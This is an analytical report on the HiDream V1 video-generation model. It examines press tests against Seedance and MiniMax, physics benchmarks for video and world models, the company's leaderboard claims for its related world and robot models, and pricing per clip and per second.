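| Model | Action | Sound | Flame | Largest flame, share of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream V1 | Ladle re-enters the wok, 2.4 s | Loudest at 2.5 s | Grows fastest at 2.6 s | 36.2% |
| Seedance 2.5 | Wine goes in, 0.25 s | Starts at 0.54 s | Ignites at 0.58 s | 54.7% |
| MiniMax H3 | No time given | Starts at 2.26 s | Ignites at 1.5 s | 30.6% |

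By these times, HiDream V1 and Seedance 2.5 put the sound before the flame, as the prompt asked, although Seedance's gap is only about one frame. MiniMax H3 put the flame first. The article gives the flame's lead as about 0.5 seconds, but the times it lists are 0.76 seconds apart. MiniMax's flame burned for only 0.6 seconds, so by those times it would have gone out before the matching sound began. The flame was also well away from the centre of the wok and from the food, which the testers considered a more fundamental mistake than the timing.

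The testers timed HiDream V1's flame at its fastest growth but the other two at ignition, which makes HiDream V1's figures look better than they should. Its first small flames could have appeared before its sound peaked. The same inconsistency might explain the two figures for MiniMax. If its flame appeared at 1.5 seconds and grew fastest at about 1.76, it would lead the sound by 0.76 seconds measured from ignition and 0.5 seconds measured from fastest growth.

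Seedance's sequence begins when the wine goes in, but HiDream V1's begins when the ladle enters the wok for a second time. In HiDream V1's clip, the wine had gone in earlier with no immediate effect, and the flames rose only once the cook began tossing. The prompt put the flames before the tossing, although in a real kitchen tossing can cause flames by bringing the vapour into contact with the burner. The intervals of about 100 milliseconds are evidence that HiDream V1 matched its picture and sound closely, but they don't show how long the wine took to react.

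Seedance's flame was the most spectacular, but it burned for more than four seconds and covered most of the wok and food, which made it the least informative. About half of the wine landed outside the wok, which the testers excused as a street-food cook's style.

The differences between the models were clearer in the noodles. HiDream V1's noodles spread out at the top when the cook tossed them, stayed closer together below, and rolled into the bowl over about 0.9 seconds. A few pieces of scallion were still stuck to the wok at 9.3 seconds. Seedance's noodles moved as one sticky lump. MiniMax's looked like a solid cake that hardly changed shape as it fell into the bowl in about 0.42 seconds.

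The testers thought MiniMax's noodles looked as if something had carried them to the bowl. The speed alone does not support this, because an object dropped from 20 centimetres lands in

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2}{9.8}} \approx 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

and so 0.42 seconds is not too fast for noodles falling from a wok. The lack of any bending is much better evidence of an error. MiniMax did well on another detail, matching the sound to the picture every time the wok hit the stove.

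AI科技评论 did not report how many times each cook tossed the food or whether he tapped the rim at the end. These are among the easiest parts of the prompt to check, and a model could generate realistic-looking noodles without following half the instructions.

### A drummer's last strike

The drummer's prompt specified two hits on a red snare drum, then one on each of two black tom-toms, then one on the bass drum, and finally a strike with crossed arms on two gold cymbals. After the last strike, the stage lights were to change from blue to red, and the crowd was to cheer as he raised his sticks.

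HiDream V1 produced the drums in the right order, with matching sounds. Its clip was the only one of the three without a hard cut or sudden jump between frames. The testers measured how much the picture changed from each frame to the next, and the largest change in HiDream V1's clip was less than five times the median, which is consistent with one continuous camera movement.

The model made one obvious mistake at the start, where a cymbal sounded before the drummer had moved. The test was designed to find this kind of error, which also counts against HiDream.ai's claim that sound and picture constrain each other during generation. However, one error does not show that the two are generally out of sync.

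The final strike was better. At about 4 seconds, the drummer's sticks came down at the height of the cymbals on both sides, and the sound covered a wide range of frequencies, as a cymbal crash should. AI科技评论 describes his arms as fully spread, so he may not have crossed them as the prompt asked. The lights began to turn red at 4.5 seconds and took about 270 milliseconds to change. According to the article, the lights followed the strike by about 200 milliseconds, but the times it gives suggest roughly half a second.

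Seedance handled the opening better than HiDream V1. Seedance's soundtrack contained only background noise for the first 0.45 seconds. The first drumbeat came at 0.47 seconds, within one frame of the sticks touching the drum at about 0.5 seconds.

The ending of Seedance's clip was much worse. At 4.66 seconds the drummer struck near the snare and a tom-tom instead of the cymbals. One frame later his arms were fully raised, the lights were red and the camera was closer. The picture changed by 11.3 times the median amount. No drummer could raise both arms in 50 milliseconds, so the testers concluded that Seedance had cut to another shot and skipped the cymbal strike. A low rumble followed, and sound in the range of human voices, which cheering would contain, appeared only after 6.5 seconds.

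The sound of that last strike is weaker evidence than the picture. It had almost no energy above 6 kilohertz, which fits a drum better than a cymbal. But Seedance's whole soundtrack stopped at about 7.9 kilohertz, so even a correctly struck cymbal would have sounded dull. Digital audio can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so this cutoff would fit a soundtrack with 16,000 samples a second. The cutoff could come from the export settings as easily as from the model.

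虎嗅网's August test gives another reason not to generalize from this drummer. In its scene with a fox in a museum, Seedance followed the camera instructions but muddled the room's layout, while MiniMax H3 kept the room consistent but missed most of the shot instructions. 虎嗅网 concluded that Seedance was better at following a director's instructions exactly. A month and a half later, Seedance left out the most important action in the drummer's prompt. The two results are compatible if Seedance's performance varies a lot between prompts or between attempts.

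### Six trials by eye

智东西 tested only HiDream V1, so its article can't show how the model compares with others. All six trials started from a reference image and a text prompt.

The first test dealt with vague instructions. A tester dictated a casual request for a video of a man on his way home from work, a little tired, who pets a dog. The dog then runs off and the man walks on. The reference image came from the middle of this story, so the model also had to work out what happened next. The video followed the story. After petting the dog, the man rested his arm on his leg, then leaned forward and swayed slightly as he stood up. 智东西 took these movements as signs of tiredness. They probably were, but asking viewers who had not read the prompt would have been a fairer test of whether he looked tired.

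The second was the cat clip, which ended at 7 seconds instead of 10. In the third, a rapper performed at a festival, and the testers deliberately left a character out of the first line of the lyrics. The line was meant to be about bass (低音, literally "low sound") booming into the chest, but the prompt had only the character for "low". HiDream V1 restored the missing character, and the rapper sang the full line clearly, with matching lip movements.

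The planner may have made the repair. HiDream.ai lists dialogue among the plan's fields, and a language model can easily complete such a phrase before the generator starts. Most users would welcome the correction, but a system that changes lyrics without telling the user could also "correct" an unusual brand name or a deliberate joke. 智东西 did not test whether the system preserves intentional oddities.

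The other three trials were about movement. In one, a hand held a screw while the other hand turned a screwdriver. The screwdriver stayed in place on the screw, which gradually went into the wood. This is a difficult scene because the hands, tool and screw all have to stay aligned. A stricter test would also count the turns, since a screw sinks by the distance between its threads with each one:

$$\text{depth} = \text{number of turns} \times \text{thread spacing}$$

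A screw with threads 2 millimetres apart needs ten turns to sink 20 millimetres. 智东西 doesn't report how many turns it made or how deep it went, so the screw could have moved at the wrong rate.

In the basketball trial, a player dribbled, stepped back and took a three-point shot in the last moments of a game. 智东西 found the players' movements fluid and judged that their muscles and the ball's flight and spin were consistent with physics. The one flaw it noted was that some players' positions shifted slightly at the end.

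A ball's curved path is a weak test of gravity, however. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ follows the path

$$y = x\tan\theta - \frac{g\,x^2}{2v^2\cos^2\theta}$$

where $x$ is the horizontal distance and $y$ the height above the hand. Playing the clip at half speed cuts both $v^2$ and the apparent gravity $g$ to a quarter, so the path stays exactly the same. A viewer could see a perfect arc in a clip whose gravity was far too weak, and only the timing would reveal it. For example, a shot from the top of the NBA's three-point line, released at 50 degrees from a height of 2.3 metres, should reach the rim in roughly 1.3 seconds. 智东西 gives no time for the shot in its clip.

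The last trial was an Olympic 100-metre final in which eight sprinters had to start together, spread out by the middle of the race and finish with two almost level. The model broadly reproduced this, and no limbs obviously passed through one another. 智东西 adds that the footsteps matched the runners' pace. That is hard to confirm by ear, because eight sprinters each taking four or five steps a second together produce 32 to 40 a second.

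For the basketball and sprint clips, the testers gave the model a description of the action as well as a single image. 智东西 therefore gives the model too much credit when its conclusion praises a strong ability to predict events from a single image. Following a description of a race is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could predict the race from a photograph of the starting line.

### How the journalists got access

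HiDream V1 was still in internal testing, so journalists probably got access through the company. AI科技评论 says it used the platform HiHarness, which belongs to HiDream.ai according to a June article by 智东西 on the company's image model. That article included links for readers who wanted to try that model. 智东西's September article on HiDream V1 has no such link and doesn't name the platform.

智东西's September article also has no statement about who arranged access or whether HiDream.ai paid for the coverage. AI科技评论 describes the platforms, prompts and settings it used but addresses neither of these points. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company chose the version of the model, helped with the prompts or saw the clips before publication, though the lack of a statement is not evidence of payment.

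智东西 describes HiDream.ai's technical approach in almost the same words as the company's release on 蕃新聞, including a full sentence about planning, joint generation and rewards. Its introduction also resembles the promotional column 司库财经 published a few hours earlier. Both begin with the same series of launches, name the same four Chinese models as a leading group and compare the top of the market to a card table. The two writers very likely worked from the same press material. That makes 智东西's praise less independent, though its testers could still have run the trials themselves and reported them accurately.

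AI科技评论 was more willing to criticize, as its report of the early cymbal shows. 雷峰网, which republished the test, had also covered the mixed reception of HiDream.ai's image model in *文生图开源第一易主，但 HiDream-O1-Image 为什么褒贬不一？* (2026), which included one user's crude dismissal of its picture quality. However, AI科技评论 wrote that it designed the three tasks to verify HiDream V1's abilities. It scored them on planning, cause and effect, and the match between picture and sound, which are the strengths HiDream.ai advertises. The test included Seedance and MiniMax mainly for comparison, and their developers might have chosen tasks with several reference clips or a long series of camera instructions.

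### What one clip can show

Both outlets describe one clip per model for each prompt, and neither gives the number of attempts. This matters because results vary, and the next attempt at the drummer might have had no early cymbal, or three. If a model gets a scene right with probability $q$ and a tester makes $m$ attempts, the chance of at least one good clip is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one good clip in five attempts. Nothing suggests that either outlet published only its best results, but readers cannot rule it out.

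A single honest attempt is not a much better measure of reliability. If a model succeeds in all of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. That limit is 95% after one success, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. A single cymbal that sounds too early proves that HiDream V1 can make that mistake, but doesn't show how often it does.

The judges also knew which model had made each clip. AI科技评论's measurements reduce this problem, because knowing the model doesn't change a measurement such as a sound occurring at 2.26 seconds. But the testers still decided what to measure, and they excused Seedance's spilled wine while treating MiniMax's misplaced flame as a serious error. Both judgments are reasonable, though another tester could have reversed them.

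The nine trials left much of what HiDream.ai says the model can do untested. None used text alone or a video as input, and no reported clip was longer than 10.07 seconds, about half the advertised maximum. The trials also used a version from mid-September, and HiDream.ai may have changed the model since.

These results are anecdotes, and measuring failure rates would take repeated trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 70%, testers would need about 60 clips from each. Sixty clips of the wok scene would mostly measure how well a model handles that scene, so 20 prompts with three clips each would be more useful. Before generating any clips, the testers would write a checklist with items such as three tosses, a flame after the wine goes in and no sound before the first strike. They would count every clip, including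 the failures.

Anyone who knew the three platforms could recognize a model from its resolution, so to keep the test blind, the testers would first convert all clips to 720p at 24 frames a second and shuffle them. At least two people would then mark each clip separately, and their disagreements would show which items on the checklist were too vague. Unlike Arena's blind votes, the completed checklists would record details such as whether a cymbal sounded too early.

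Further trials could separate the planner's effect from the video generator's. The testers would write one detailed plan and give it to all three models, with automatic rewriting switched off where the platform allows it. If HiDream V1 then lost its lead in the noodle scene, that lead probably came from its planner.

Journalists rarely go this far, partly because of the cost. 光锥智能, in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了* (2026), reported spending 100 yuan (about 14 US dollars) on just a few videos. Its November comparison still considered failed attempts, speed and how closely each clip followed the prompt and reference images, to find which model most reliably produces a usable video. It covered Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, but not HiDream V1.

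## Controlled tests of whether video models follow physics

The journalists' nine trials were too few to test HiDream.ai's largest claims, that physical laws guide HiDream V1 and that it is part of a system of world models. Researchers have tested other video models on both points, using prepared scenes with known outcomes.

### Plausible clips, correct predictions and responses to actions

Ying, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WBench*, a benchmark for world models, write such a model's prediction of how an environment will change as

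$$o_{t+1} \sim f_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, such as the next stretch of video. The model $f_\theta$ generates it from all the observations, $o_{\le t}$, and actions, $a_{\le t}$, so far. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples one outcome from a range of possible ones.

"The model understands physics" can mean three things. The weakest meaning is that its clips look plausible, so a viewer who sees a dropped ball notices nothing wrong. A stronger one is that the model predicts correctly, so the ball lands when and where a real one would, even in a scene unlike the training footage. The third is that the model responds correctly to actions, so if someone catches the ball halfway down, the ball stays in the hand.

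A fall can look realistic with gravity at half its normal strength, so a realistic clip doesn't establish that a model follows physics. Predicting an undisturbed fall correctly also doesn't establish that a model can respond to actions, since it may have no way to receive them. HiDream.ai says users give HiDream V1 instructions before it generates a clip and don't intervene while the clip runs. The company assigns real-time interaction to HiDream-O1-World instead.

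Other developers also use the term "world model" loosely. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, finds that it refers to three different kinds of object. Only four of the benchmarks turn a model's prediction into an action that a robot executes.

### A falling ball

If air resistance is negligible, an object dropped from rest falls a distance $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$. Measuring $s$ and $t$ in a clip therefore gives the clip's gravity, $g = 2s/t^2$. The table shows how far a ball should have fallen on Earth, Mars and the Moon.

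| Time since release | Earth (9.81 m/s²) | Mars (3.7 m/s²) | Moon (1.6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.9 cm | 1.9 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 0.2 s | 19.6 cm | 7.4 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 0.3 s | 44.1 cm | 16.7 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 0.4 s | 78.5 cm | 29.6 cm | 12.8 cm |
| Time to fall 1 metre | 0.45 s | 0.74 s | 1.12 s |

In each column, the distances covered in successive tenths of a second have the ratio 1:3:5:7. A generated ball can follow this pattern, and so accelerate steadily, but still accelerate much too slowly.

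Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested falling balls in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*. In videos from most of the models they tested, the ball's positions were spaced more like those of a ball falling on the Moon or Mars than on Earth.

A slow fall is not always a physical error, because a video shows pixels instead of metres. If the scene is really $a$ times as large as the tester assumes, and the clip stretches time by a factor $k$, the measured gravity is

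$$g_{\text{measured}} = \frac{g}{a\,k^2}$$

If the ball is twice as wide as the tester thinks and the clip is in mild slow motion ($k = 1.2$), the measured gravity is 3.4 m/s², slightly less than on Mars, even though nothing in the scene breaks the laws of physics.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also used a test with two balls, which avoids this problem. Balls released together at different heights should fall equal distances in equal times, and their landing times should satisfy

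$$\frac{h_1}{h_2} = \frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2}$$

Both balls are in the same clip, so any mistake about scale or playback speed affects them equally and cancels out when they are compared. For example, balls dropped from 0.5 and 1 metre should land after 0.32 and 0.45 seconds. If both land after 0.45 seconds, the lower ball implies a gravity of 4.9 m/s² and the higher one 9.8 m/s², a mismatch that no choice of scale or playback speed can remove.

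Most of the models failed this test too. In one example, the higher ball fell a much shorter distance than the lower one in the same time. The researchers then trained a small add-on for a 5-billion-parameter Wan model on only 100 examples. With the add-on, the higher ball reached its expected position and the spacing was closer to what it would be on Earth.

The same test would suit HiDream V1, whose clips in the press tests ran at 30 frames a second. A one-metre fall lasts about 14 frames, so misjudging the landing by one frame changes the estimate of $g$ by about 15%. That is precise enough to distinguish Earth's gravity from Mars's in a single clip, but detecting a 5% error would require measuring the object's position throughout the fall and repeating the test over many clips.

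### Comparisons with filmed experiments

Most physical events have no formula as simple as the one for a falling ball. To test a model on these, researchers can film a real experiment, give the model the beginning of the video and compare its continuation with the rest of the footage.

Physics-IQ, one of the best-known of these benchmarks, uses 396 real videos of solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of world models, the scenes are filmed from three fixed viewpoints, and the scoring checks both where and when things move. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), which builds on the same videos, argues that scores for visual coherence do not directly show whether a generated continuation follows the causes and effects of a real experiment.

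One simple way to make such a comparison is to mark the moving pixels in each video and divide their overlap by their combined area:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of moving pixels in the real video and $B$ the set in the generated one. The score is very sensitive to timing when the videos are compared frame by frame. After 0.4 seconds, a falling ball moves about 13 centimetres per frame at 30 frames a second, so a 10-centimetre-wide ball that is one frame late doesn't overlap with the real one at all. Combining the movement from all frames before comparing would keep the delay from lowering the score, because both balls follow the same path.

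The filmed outcome is also sometimes only one of several correct ones. A tower of blocks can collapse in many ways, and a model would lose points for generating a realistic collapse in another direction. These comparisons are most informative when the starting conditions largely determine the outcome, as with a pendulum or a ball rolling down a ramp.

For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts watched clips that five leading models generated from real videos of clear physical processes. They marked when each error occurred and explained what was wrong, producing 10,990 explanations in 22 categories. They found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of the clips shown from an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of those shown from a first-person viewpoint.

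The models may handle individual events better than these percentages suggest. If a clip contains ten interactions and the model gets each one right 84% of the time, independently of the others, about 83% of clips will still have at least one error. That accuracy may be good enough for a filmmaker who can cut around a mistake, but a robot that uses such a model to plan ten steps ahead would usually rely on at least one false event.

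*PhyGround* (2026) scores video models separately on 13 physical laws covering solid objects, fluids and light. It has 250 prompts, each with a written description of the expected outcome. In a large study, people judged clips from eight models. The separate scores can show that a model handles reflections well but collisions badly, which an average would hide.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) uses measurements instead of human ratings. It tests eight models on 40 tasks, whose topics include mechanics, surface tension, electromagnetism and changes of state. An automatic evaluator first checks that the required objects and events are identifiable, then measures quantities such as positions and angles. It compares these with the relationship that physics requires, so it needs no reference video. Performance varied a lot between tasks, and the models were better at keeping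 a scene coherent over time than at passing the explicit physics tests.

### Have video models learned physics?

The most persuasive argument that video models have learned physics is based on their training task. A network that has to reconstruct millions of real clips does better if it keeps track of speed, weight and material, because these affect what happens next. It could acquire a working knowledge of physics from footage without being able to state an equation, just as people learned to catch balls long before anyone wrote down the laws of motion.

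Physical plausibility seems to improve as video models do. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), an automatic judge answers detailed questions about each clip. Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.69 and 0.68 on the physics questions, and both scored far higher overall than the older open models Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern across 20 models in WBench, where the correlation between physical scores and video quality was 0.84.

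The 100-example add-on for Wan may be the best evidence. That is very little data for learning how objects fall, so the original model had probably learned much of it already and needed only an adjustment. The original model's weak gravity could come from the slow-motion footage common online. A model trained on a mixture of normal and slow motion could reproduce that mixture accurately and still fail a test that assumes normal speed.

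However, slow-motion footage doesn't explain why two balls in the same clip would fall at different rates, since no ordinary camera setting does that. This failure suggests that the models had learned how each ball typically falls, without applying a common rule to both. The add-on may also have learned only how balls fall from its 100 examples, in which case it would fail on a dropped book or a jet of water.

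The correlation with video quality also has two possible explanations. Better models may follow physics better, or automatic judges may overrate the physics of attractive clips. *Physics Question Scene Graph* gives some reason to distrust such judges. Its physics scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 when GPT-5.5 answered the questions, and at only 0.57 even when people answered them.

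A cleaner test would train a model only on simulated motion, so that researchers know exactly which speeds and masses it has seen, and then test it on others. Suppose every training clip shows a ball hitting a stationary ball of equal mass. In a perfectly elastic, head-on collision, the moving ball stops and the other takes over its speed. The general rule for the first ball's speed afterward is

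$$v_1' = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,v_1$$

If the stationary ball is three times as heavy, the first ball should bounce back at half its original speed. A model that copies the most similar training clip would make the first ball stop instead. To get this right, the model needs training clips with a range of masses and has to learn how the outcome depends on mass. Testers would then use a mass outside that range.

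Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model whose training footage is secret, because a scene that seems new may closely resemble that footage. They can still change one condition, such as the height from which an object is dropped, and measure whether the generated video changes by the right amount. *PhysResponse* (2026) tests video models with controlled changes like these.

These studies suggest that leading video models have learned many patterns in everyday motion. They provide much weaker evidence that the models apply general laws, and the two-ball test is direct evidence that most of the models it tested did not.

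### Where HiDream V1 stands

HiDream.ai's launch release on 蕃新聞 describes physical understanding as a core ability of HiDream V1 but gives no physics score. The closest thing to a physical measurement is that the journalists timed the wok and drummer clips, but they did not measure acceleration or momentum.

The release lists achievements by models related to HiDream V1 and describes all four HiDream-O1 lines as sharing one architecture. HiDream.ai could therefore argue that success in simulating worlds and controlling robots is also evidence about the video model. Whether that argument holds depends on what the tests of the world and robot models measure.

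### HiDream-O1-World's score on WBench

HiDream-O1-World generates a scene that a user can move through and change. HiDream.ai reported in a 24 August release on LiveNews.co.nz that the model averaged 80.9 on WBench's navigation board, with a score of 73.3 in the physical dimension.

The navigation board uses 158 cases. Each starts with an image and a description, followed by a series of moves such as "forward, left, left, right". WBench estimates the camera's path in the generated video and compares it with the path the commands should produce. In some cases the moves cancel out, so the video should end on the same view it started with. This tests whether a model responds to actions, though mostly to movements of the viewpoint.

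The board's average gives equal weight to video quality, agreement with the described setting, navigation, consistency and physics, so a model can have a high average without good physics. Across the 20 models that Ying and colleagues tested, the correlation between navigation and physics scores was −0.15, so how well a model follows movement commands barely predicts how well it follows physics.

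The physical score is the average of two parts, both scored by AI judges. For causal fidelity, a vision-language model checks frames from the whole video for effects without causes, objects that vanish and similar errors. It also judges the video on whichever of seven topics apply to the scene, such as collisions, fluids and reflections. For visual plausibility, a second model, trained on expert ratings, checks for distorted shapes and objects that pass through one another, but neither part measures how fast objects fall.

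Ying and colleagues compared WBench's scores with blind votes from 400 people. For every aspect they checked, the rank correlation was at least 0.94. This supports using the benchmark to rank models, but each check covered only four to six models. With six models, swapping two in adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94. The researchers warn that their AI judges may be less reliable for subtle physical effects.

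*Zing-0.5* (2026) lists selected official results as of 9 September. The table below adds results from *EchoWM* (2026) for two ordinary video generators, Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7.

| Model | Physical | Consistency | Navigation | Setting | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-Echo-1.5 | 70.6 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Zing-0.5 | 73.8 | 88.5 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
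| HiDream-O1-World | 73.3 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| Kling 3.0 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| Wan 2.7 | 71.8 | 81.6 | 64.4 | 91.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

HiDream-O1-World, a specialized world model, has a strong physical score, but it is only 1.5 points higher than that of Wan 2.7, which follows movement commands much less well. The world model's main advantage over the ordinary generators is in navigation, which HiDream V1 isn't designed for.

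HiDream.ai also claimed that HiDream-O1-World beat the "industry average" by 13.6% in visual plausibility and 12.7% in causal fidelity, but did not define that average. It may have used the 20 models in the original WBench paper, whose mean scores were 58.8 and 70.7. Raising these by the stated percentages gives 66.8 and 79.7. The mean of those two scores is 73.2, almost exactly HiDream-O1-World's physical score. If so, the comparison includes several weak models. Wan 2.7 had already scored 83.3 for causal fidelity in May, higher than the 79.7 implied for HiDream-O1-World.

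One of the company's two claims of first place, made in August about the navigation board, is well supported. *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026) reproduces the board as of 12 August, when HiDream-O1-World had the highest average of any submitted model, 80.7. The paper reports 80.8 for its own model, but its developers had not submitted that result and did not count such small margins as wins.

HiDream-O1-World led only briefly. By 9 September, three entries were ahead of it, two by only 0.1 points. In October, *World-in-Context* (2026) reported 81.5 for a model with 5 billion parameters. The company's claim that 88.0 for consistency was part of "the best overall performance on the board" is easy to misread as meaning that 88.0 was the highest consistency score. One version of LingBot-World already had 89.9 on 12 August.

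In September, HiDream.ai wrote that the model had once ranked first on WBench's "overall" leaderboard. Meituan LongCat keeps a separate board for the full test on the benchmark's website, which adds tasks such as changing the weather or switching between first- and third-person views. In May that board covered nine models, all controlled by text. The scores HiDream.ai published in August come from the navigation board, so "overall" probably refers to that board's average column. The evidence supports the company's August wording rather than its September wording.

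HiDream-O1-World's physical score doesn't apply to HiDream V1, even if the two share a basic architecture. According to the August release, HiDream-O1-World has a memory of the scene's three-dimensional structure and adjusts part of itself while it runs. It also trained on simulated collisions, fluids, soft objects and projectiles. HiDream.ai mentions none of these in its launch release for HiDream V1. If they account for much of the physical score, a video model without them would do worse.

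WBench already tests ordinary video generators, so a direct comparison is possible. It turns each command into text and generates one clip per turn, using the last frame of each clip as the starting image for the next. HiDream V1 accepts an image and text, so anyone with access could test it the same way. The model sets the length of its clips automatically, which might complicate the test if users cannot override it.

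### HiDream-O1-Embodied's score on RoboColiseum

HiDream-O1-Embodied controls robots. On 8 September, HiDream.ai announced in *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026) that the model had taken first place on RoboColiseum's robustness leaderboard with a score of 0.692. A month earlier, the second-place score on that leaderboard was 0.640, according to a snapshot in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026).

*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated robot a task, such as picking up a particular object, and scores how well it does. Its robustness track keeps the goal the same but may change the lighting or background, move the camera or drop some of its frames, start the robot in a different position, or reword the instruction. None of these changes alters gravity, mass or friction.

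This test also differs from HiDream V1's task because a physics simulator calculates how objects move, and the robot model only chooses the robot's actions. If the robot drops a cup, the simulator makes it fall at the right speed regardless of what the model has learned about gravity, whereas HiDream V1 has to generate the fall itself. A good robustness score shows that a model recognizes objects and acts reliably when the picture is poor, but it is little evidence of how well a model generates motion.

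HiDream.ai also trained the robot model on incomplete and noisy images, much like those in the test. This training is sensible, but it explains the score more directly than a general understanding of physics would.

The robot's performance may be linked to video generation through its training data. HiDream.ai says it used its models to turn recordings of human movement from the company Noitom into about 100 times as much training data, by varying backgrounds, lighting and objects. If that data improved the robot's performance, the motion in the generated clips must have been accurate enough to be useful. But HiDream.ai doesn't identify HiDream V1 as the source of the clips or compare robots trained with and without them.

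The simulator appears to be a reasonable guide to real robots. Yin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task, so tasks that are hard in reality also tend to be hard in the simulator. The simulated scores could still all be too high, and the researchers note that readers would need the individual pairs of scores to judge the uncertainty.

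By November, HiDream-O1-Embodied's robustness score had risen to 79.78 out of 100, but another model, Prime-0, had 86.53. HiDream-O1-Embodied had the best spatial-reasoning score of the 12 selected models, 74.37, and ranked second overall, with 76.92 to the leader's 77.54.

Success on these tests may not carry over to harder robot tasks. RoboColiseum's second season added precise assembly, finger control and whole-body movement, and tested models across several kinds of robot. The published results don't include HiDream-O1-Embodied. Three other robot-control models appear in both seasons, with overall scores of 46 to 58 in the first and 5 to 12 in the second. The tasks and training differed, so the drop doesn't measure a loss of ability, but it does show that a high score on the original tracks doesn't guarantee a high score on other tasks.

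## Access, prices and rules

HiDream.ai said in a 17 September release on 蕃新聞 that it planned to move HiDream V1 from internal testing to public use "soon" through its HiHarness website, but it gave no date or price. It also did not mention an API, which would let customers' own software request clips. The company does not appear to have announced a public opening since then, or published a price list, API documentation or downloadable weights.

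Arena's 1 December table lists a median cost of $0.97 per video for HiDream V1, which is indirect evidence that a price exists. HiDream V1 is not among the 23 of 51 models that Arena names as having too little cost data to plot. Arena may have taken the cost from a public price list or from a private arrangement with the company, so an ordinary customer might pay a different price or be unable to buy clips at all.

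HiDream.ai could still release the weights, but its record is mixed. It released those of the 8-billion-parameter *HiDream-O1-Image* but kept the much larger Pro version closed. For now, a studio that wants to run a leading video model on its own computers can use an alternative such as MiniMax H3, which Arena lists as the best open model.

### Cost per video and cost per second

Nine models rank above HiDream V1 in Arena's votes, and only the top-ranked one, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, costs less per video, at $0.70. Among the others, MiniMax H3 costs $1.30, Kling 4.0 $1.54, Wan 3.0 $2.00 and Seedance 2.5, at 720p, $2.31.

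These figures are hard to compare because Arena does not give the length of the clips. If a model costs $p$ per second and a clip lasts $L$ seconds, the clip costs

$$C = pL$$

A low cost per video can mean a low price per minute or just a short clip. On Arena, for example, the median cost per video is $1.00 for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and twice that for Wan 3.0. But in the 26 October table from Artificial Analysis, a minute of 1080p video costs $9.12 with Gemini and $12.00 with Wan, only 32% more. At those prices, Arena's medians correspond to 6.6 seconds of Gemini video and 10 seconds of Wan video.

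HiDream V1 costs $0.97 per clip, which could be anywhere from about 19 cents a second, for a 5-second clip, to 5 cents a second, for a 20-second one. The table below shows how many seconds of 1080p video $0.97 would buy from other models, with yuan prices converted at seven to the dollar.

| Model | Date of price | Price | Per second | Seconds for $0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 26 October | $34.12 per minute | $0.57 | 1.7 |
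| Wan 3.0 | 26 October | $12.00 per minute | $0.20 | 4.9 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | 15 October | 0.75 yuan per second | $0.11 | 9.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 26 October | $4.80 per minute | $0.08 | 12.1 |
| MAGI-2 | 25 November | 0.5 yuan per second | $0.07 | 13.6 |
| P-Video | Undated | $0.04 per second | $0.04 | 24.3 |

The model's shortest clips last 5 seconds, so if Arena's HiDream V1 clips were also 1080p, it costs less per second than Seedance 2.5 and at least slightly less than Wan 3.0. It costs less than MAGI-2 only if a $0.97 HiDream clip lasts about 14 seconds or more.

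Pruna AI's P-Video is cheaper than even a 20-second HiDream V1 clip at that price. It has the same maximum length and resolution, according to Cloudflare's *P-Video* page. HiDream V1's quality might justify its higher price, since Arena's ratings imply that it would win about 78% of votes against P-Video.

The $0.97 price for MiniMax H3 may be too low. Artificial Analysis ranks a 768p version of the model, although all the prices are for 1080p, according to a footnote. Atlas Cloud (2026), which resells access to video models, charged 14 cents a second for H3 on 3 August. At that rate, $0.97 buys only about 7 seconds. The reseller's markup, a different resolution or a later price cut could explain the gap.

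Atlas Cloud's test also shows how default settings can distort a cost per video. The default clip was 8 seconds long and cost $1.12 on its website, but was 5 seconds long and cost $0.70 through its API. The model and the price per second were the same, so the website's default clip cost 60% more only because it was longer.

HiDream V1 automatically sets a clip's length to fit the action, which could make budgeting harder. If HiDream.ai charged 10 cents a second, a clip could cost anywhere from 50 cents to two dollars. An advertising agency ordering hundreds of clips would want either a fixed price per clip or a way to cap the length.

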